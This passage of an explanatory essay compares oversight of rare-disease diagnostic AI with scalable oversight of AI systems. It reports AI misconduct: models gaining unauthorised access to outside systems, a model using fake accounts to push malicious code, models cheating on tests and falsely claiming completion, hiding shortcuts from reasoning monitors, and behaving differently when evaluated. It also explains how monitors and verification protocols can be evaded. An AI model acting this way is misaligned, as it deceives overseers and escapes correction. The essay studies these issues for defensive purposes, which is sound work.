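When reviewers used RaDaR, confident mistakes rose from about one case in five to one in three. A hospital that treated their confident verdicts as settled answers would collect more right answers than it would without RaDaR, but also more wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the difference is large.

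More physicians dropped out of the RaDaR group than the control group. The team randomised physicians in pairs, which should have put about 42 in each group, but only 36 finished in the RaDaR group and 40 in the control group. Even if the six missing from the RaDaR group had got every case wrong and the two missing from the control group had got every case right, RaDaR's advantage would still be about 11 points, so dropout alone cannot explain it.

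The use of written cases is a bigger limitation, and a common one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies in this field use written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Like the replay of RaDaR on old records, the trial included only patients with rare diseases, so it could not measure false alarms.

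### DeepRare against five specialists

Specialists do better than the physicians in that trial, but they are still often wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five specialists on 163 Xinhua cases. All five had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases, and they could use search engines and reference works but not AI. The specialists ranked the correct diagnosis first in 54.6% of cases (Recall@1), compared with 64.4% for DeepRare. They included it in their top five in 65.6% of cases (Recall@5), compared with 78.5% for DeepRare, though they could list fewer than five diseases if they felt sure.

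The team excluded 37 poorly documented cases from the original 200. If both sides had failed on all 37, their Recall@1 figures would have been about 52% and 45%. The exclusions therefore make both sides look better but don't change the comparison much, unless one side handles sparse notes better than the other.

It matters more that the physicians saw only the HPO terms extracted from each patient's notes, which for Xinhua patients averaged four. This gave DeepRare and the physicians the same information, but a specialist would normally read the full notes and examine the patient. RaDaR's Recall@5 at Peking Union fell by almost half when it had only HPO terms, and doctors' accuracy probably drops a lot too. The result is good evidence that DeepRare interprets a short list of terms better than a typical specialist does, but weak evidence about which of them would do better in a clinic.

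A single specialist working from such a list would also be a poor reference standard. If DeepRare's errors and the specialist's were unrelated, both would name the right disease in only about 35% of cases (0.644 × 0.546), just over half of DeepRare's true accuracy of 64.4%.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Judging a suggested diagnosis may be easier than producing one, but it exposes the reviewer to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

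Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. That 14-point drop is averaged over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in only three, so the drop on those three was probably about 29 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so.

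The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

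Specialists may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each, first unaided, then with a list of ten diseases from a language model, and finally with the model's reasoning. Recently trained physicians and those from other specialties improved significantly, but haematologists, who started from a higher level, did not. When the right disease was missing from the list, physicians rarely improved, and seeing the reasoning did not help. This is weak evidence that incorrect lists did harm, because Yu and colleagues counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, and a list without the right disease could hardly have improved a diagnosis.

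Asking reviewers for their own answer first does not prevent automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each before seeing the answer and sources from CORA, an AI assistant. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's output, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 such decisions where they thought a source supported CORA, but in only 2 of the other 25.

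The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been on harder questions. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a persuasive citation as proof. Many of DeepRare's wrong diagnoses also came with relevant references.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it, which would weaken the hospital's independent check. The medical evidence is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced colonoscopy doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of procedures done without AI. However, only 19 doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found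 per procedure did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the period and 27.2% after it. That is reassuring, but the 95% interval allows a fall to about 23%, and the study was not randomised.

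Randomised experiments outside medicine have found that people who use AI do worse in the short term once it is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI for the last three. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, but people chose how to use the AI, so the type of use may not explain this difference.

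The session took about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments like this do not establish a lasting loss of skill. These experiments also tested members of the public on arithmetic, so a hospital has to measure the effect on its own reviewers.

### A review procedure

A hospital could organise its reviews as follows:

1. **Record an independent judgment.** The reviewer reads the full file without the tool's answer and enters up to five diagnoses, a confidence for each, and any diseases they can rule out. The system then locks the entry.
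2. **Show the AI's answer.** The reviewer accepts it, rejects it or leaves the case open, and notes which finding decided the matter. The hospital keeps both entries.
3. **Split reviewers by specialty.** Each case goes to someone in the relevant field and someone outside it, and the hospital reports their results separately.
4. **Insert cases with known answers.** Some come with the right diagnosis and others with a wrong one. Reviewers know that such cases exist but not which they are, and planted diagnoses never enter a patient's record.
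5. **Measure the catch rate**, which is the share of planted errors that reviewers reject. The hospital also counts how often they reject right diagnoses, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Reviewers can still benefit from AI if they record and lock their own judgment before seeing its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The locked entry also shows whether a reviewer agreed with the tool independently or only after seeing its answer. For cases with known answers, comparing locked entries from year to year shows whether reviewers' unaided accuracy is falling.

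The split in step 3 should be by disease as well as by the reviewer's seniority. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular presentation. A senior cardiologist might be no better than a trainee at judging a rare skin disease.

### How many errors to plant

The tool's own errors can take a long time to appear. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Rare-disease tools are wrong far more often, but nobody knows which of their answers on unconfirmed cases are wrong.

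Suppose a hospital expects its reviewers to catch about 70% of errors and wants to know the true rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of planted errors it needs is roughly

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² = 81

Estimating the catch rate to within 15 points would take 36 errors, and estimating it to within 5 points would take 323. The hospital would need a separate set of errors for each group it wants to measure, so estimating the rate to within 10 points in three specialties would take 243 errors, or 81 each.

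The errors should be in different cases, because an error that fools one reviewer will often fool the others. If nine reviewers all judged the same nine errors, and verdicts on the same error had a correlation of 0.3, the hospital's 81 verdicts would carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. Each confirmed case can still be used twice, with the right diagnosis shown to one reviewer and a wrong one to another.

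The catch rate allows the hospital to correct the reviewers' verdicts on cases without an answer. Suppose they reject 30% of the tool's diagnoses in unsolved cases, and that tests with known answers show they catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of right diagnoses. The estimated share of wrong diagnoses is

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 33%

If reviewers caught 14 of only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be 46% to 88%, and the estimated share of wrong diagnoses could range from 26% to 56%. With 81 planted errors, that estimated share would range from about 29% to 40%, before allowing for chance in the other two rates.

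The correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as the tool's own, so the best source for them is the tool's past mistakes on cases that doctors have since confirmed. In the specialists' review of DeepRare's failures, 38.5% were close mimics, meaning diseases that closely resemble the right one. At that rate, about 31 of the 81 planted errors would be close mimics. If reviewers caught only 12 of those 31 but 45 of the 50 other errors, their overall catch rate would still be 70%, even though their approval would be weak evidence against a close mimic. The hospital should therefore report the catch rates for the two kinds of error separately.

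Reviewers may also look harder when every second case contains a wrong answer, as in the Pakistani trial, than when the tool is usually right. Planting one error in every ten cases would be more realistic for a fairly accurate tool, but collecting 81 errors would then take 810 reviews.

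## What carries over to scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI whose work people cannot easily judge, either because checking takes too long or because they lack the knowledge. A doctor deciding whether to trust a tool that suggests a disease they have never seen faces much the same problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. A user could judge the result well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that after every training attempt. The robot therefore has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. Later work turned to tasks that people could not judge even if they had hours to do it.

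### How a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system

Task decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a question into parts, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model.

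The first experiments used simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. Real people have had more trouble. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

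In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. A debater can win by pointing out one flaw in a false argument, so the judge may only have to assess that flaw. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about long stories.

| Experiment | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
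|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Program that recognises digits from six pixels | Pixels chosen at random | 59% | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One debater arguing for an assigned answer | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

In the story experiments, only the debaters could read the text. The judges lacked information, which is an easier problem to fix than having the information and not understanding it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat letting the judge answer alone on questions of this kind, but that results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that the honest one cannot find the flaw in it.

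Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 70% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at GPT-2's level performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. These calculations require correct labels, so nobody can measure the gap on a task that only the strong model can do.

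Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight on questions that experts can settle. Non-experts try to get good answers from a model that knows things they don't, and experts then grade the answers. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer exam questions and questions about long passages with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Participants did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The randomised trial of RaDaR resembled a sandwiching experiment, because the physicians rarely knew the disease and the researchers did. The trial also showed why accuracy isn't enough to judge an oversight method, since physicians with RaDaR made more correct diagnoses but also more confident wrong ones.

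The success of oversight depends heavily on the gap in ability between supervisor and system. Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models play four oversight games and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, that gap would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. The estimated success rates were about 52% in debate, 14% in a game of finding a hidden deceiver, 10% in finding sabotaged code and 9% in a simulated conflict. The models are now old, but success probably still depends on the gap.

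### Methods that carry over

Auditing a random sample of unflagged cases is as useful in oversight as in a hospital. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the set, which contained a fourth incident, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

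The first pass cleared the remaining 472 million or so. If people read a random 3,000 of those and found no incidents, the rule of three would put the incident rate below 0.1%, which still allows for up to 472,000 incidents. Ruling out as few as ten would take a random sample of more than 100 million. In a hospital, one in a hundred of the patients a tool doesn't flag may be a missed case, so an audit of a thousand is informative. A similar audit of AI transcripts can measure common failures, such as shortcuts in coding tasks, but it can't rule out a few disasters. The sample must also be drawn from all transcripts, including those nobody thought to search.

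Developers can create confirmed cases for testing an indirect check by planting flaws in a model, much as a hospital plants wrong diagnoses to test its reviewers. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth could only query the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. If we treat the teams as interchangeable despite their different access, three successes in four give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. The teams also investigated only one model, and a flaw that researchers trained into it may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The method is sound, but developers would need to plant many more flaws of different kinds to learn how often their checks work.

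Abstention also carries over. A coding agent can stop and ask a person when its confidence is low, and a developer can certify the confidence threshold with the same statistics a hospital would use. Developers often have many past cases whose answers arrived within hours, so certification can be easier than in rare disease. The certificate becomes invalid when the developer changes the model or users bring harder work. On questions that span several fields, specialists can help measure accuracy by ruling out options, as Yin and colleagues proposed.

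Time-stamped predictions let outsiders see when a developer was wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. Because the earlier rating was on record, readers could compare it with what Anthropic learned later. Before each release, a developer could also record how often it expects its monitors to raise an alarm and how many of those alarms it expects to be real.

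For the most serious risks, however, waiting for the outcome is too dangerous. A hospital can follow patients for five years, learn which diagnoses were right, and use the results to improve the diagnostic tool, but a developer cannot release a model to find out whether it will cause a catastrophe.

### A disease does not adapt to the test

Kyra's HSPB8 variant was the same at 27 as at 9, and no test she took could have made it harder to find. Her symptoms changed, but not in response to what her doctors were looking for. Training can change a model in response to what its evaluators look for, because it rewards whatever gets a good score.

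Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without doing the task, but the penalty also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.

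Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that flagged every mention would have raised fewer alarms even though the model was taking more shortcuts. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, which gave it evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote.

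This was a small training run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not apply elsewhere. The explanation is fairly convincing, though, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has also exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

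A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated caused the improvement. If it was awareness, the better results are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same doubt about alignment benchmarks in general, because training may simply have taught models to do well on them.

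An AI tool that diagnoses rare diseases can adapt to the checks used in its training, even though the diseases can't. A hospital that trained a tool to pass a citation review might get better citations but the same wrong diagnoses. It could discover this by comparing the diagnoses with later genetic results, which the training did not affect. The nearest equivalent in oversight is to keep some checks out of training entirely. This prevents a model from learning to pass those particular checks, though it may still detect that it is being tested.

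### Judgments that no later test will settle

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the research agents is scheming.

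Splitting the assessment into smaller tasks doesn't remove the need for judgment. Some tasks have clear answers, such as checking whether a proof is valid, but others don't, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new model. Experts may disagree about that, or agree because they share a mistake, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Much of the case for decomposition depends on whether this is true of safety research, which is an open question.

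Geneticists face similar questions when they decide whether a variant causes a disease, but a hospital can learn how accurate they are. Some of their conclusions change when new evidence arrives, and other patients' test results can confirm or contradict them. This feedback is incomplete, but it gives the hospital some basis for deciding how far to trust an expert on an unsolved case. There is no comparable record for judgments about models more capable than people.

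Putting the parts back together is also hard, because errors in different parts may have the same cause. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being right. If it is, the papers reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. If it isn't, they are worthless and the probability stays at its starting value of 20%. The overall probability is

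0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

This is about 20 times the figure someone who took the theory for granted would report. Another hundred papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 2%.

LIRICAL makes a related mistake when it multiplies the likelihood ratios of overlapping features. Confirmed cases can expose that error, because the diagnoses would be right less often than LIRICAL's probabilities imply. A safety assessment of a new model has no such set of past cases to show that its 0.1% should have been 2.1%.

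Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Agents that share training data and weights may make the same errors, as models that check each other's diagnoses do. Training on human approval also removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Agents can produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. In developers' tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of attempts.

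One could object that science has corrected many of its shared mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that correction comes too late if a mistaken assessment leads to the release of a dangerous model. This reply is strong for irreversible harm but weaker for ordinary failures, which developers can discover and fix after release. The paper also does not measure how often AI-written safety research is wrong in ways that reviewers miss, so it shows one way the plan could fail but not how likely that is.

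### Replies from interactive proofs and conformal methods

Interactive proofs allow a weak verifier to check a powerful prover by asking it questions. Debate can be very efficient in this framework, but only if one of the two debaters is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for some tasks. These tasks are long calculations that rely on many small judgments, such as a legal review of hundreds of pages of company records. The calculation must be robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small share of the judgments changed.

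If changing up to 5% of the judgments would not change the result, a prover that reports a wrong result but does the rest of the calculation correctly must have got more than 5% of the judgments wrong. Checking 59 judgments at random then has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The prover could avoid detection by adjusting its answers to the questions it is asked. To prevent this, the verifier saves the prover's state after it has worked out all its answers, asks about one judgment, then restores the saved state before asking about another, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. The rest of the protocol checks that the calculation follows from the judgments.

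In an experiment where a digit classifier supplied the judgments, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments, even for a calculation that used 67 million. Checking was faster than repeating the whole calculation when the calculation used more than about seven million judgments, and for the largest calculation it took an eighth as long.

The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, which many agents can do. Robustness is another serious limit, because a diagnosis that depends on one variant would fail if that variant were misjudged, and a safety assessment may depend just as heavily on whether one experiment is relevant. The protocol also treats the human judgments as correct by definition, so it can reduce the number of judgments people have to make but can't correct a bias they share.

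Zhang and colleagues allow for the checker's mistakes. In their protocol, a person checks parts of a model's argument, accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after any failure. Suppose a false claim has at most a 90% chance of passing each check. Its chance of passing 29 checks is then at most 4.7%. But if the person wrongly fails a true claim in 1% of checks, that claim has only a 75% chance of passing all 29. Adding checks would reject more false claims but also more true ones. Someone also has to establish the 90% and the 1% for each kind of task, and nobody yet knows how to do that for judgments about an experiment's relevance.

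Conformal methods can limit how often an agent does something undesirable. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weaker overseers score each action the agent is considering and compare it with a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × overseers' concern

where λ sets how cautious the agent must be. After each action, the system changes λ by an amount proportional to the loss minus the target rate. With a target of 5%, a violation (a loss of 1) raises λ by 0.95 units and a safe action (a loss of 0) lowers it by 0.05. One violation therefore cancels out 19 safe actions, which holds the long-run rate to about 1 in 20. This works even if the situations change or an adversary chooses them, as long as enough caution always leads to a safe action.

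In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and violation rates closely matched the targets in both coding and text-based games. But the system has to observe whether each action caused a violation. If it relied on a model's written reasoning and 36.4% of violations went unmentioned, as with the shortcuts in Google's training run, holding the visible rate at 5% would leave the true rate at about 7.9%. The method also controls an average, which offers little protection if a single violation could be catastrophic. It is best suited to frequent, reversible mistakes that are discovered quickly.

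None of these methods solves the recombination problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing possible solutions on research projects that finished after a model's training ended, so that evaluators have the results but the training data doesn't include them. This is equivalent to replaying old patient records. They also propose hiding errors in a collection of papers to see which ones reviewers catch, and testing how well agents predict groups of related events. The outcomes would then expose overconfidence in an agent that treats related events as independent.

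### Anthropic's low-risk verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how these problems arise in practice. It rates as "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Misalignment here means acting on goals the developers did not intend. Two of the four supporting claims use the word "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the current models' training and behavioural tests.

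Four such claims can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they are independent enough. Several could be wrong together if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the report lists as a limitation. According to ai.rud.is, the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

METR published a review of that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

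That last doubt is about sensitivity, the chance that Anthropic's methods would detect a high risk if there were one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods correctly give a low rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would detect a high risk 80% of the time, a low rating reduces the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 2%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, a low rating reduces that chance only to about 9%, so the reader learns almost nothing from it. The obvious way to measure the detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many the methods find.

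METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions. Some examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report therefore saw a selective sample, much as an evaluator does when a hospital confirms only some of its cases.

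The evidence was hard to combine even with more access. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

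A verdict that relies on a model's capabilities being limited needs to be rechecked as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic may therefore stop being true of newer models before anyone can detect the change.
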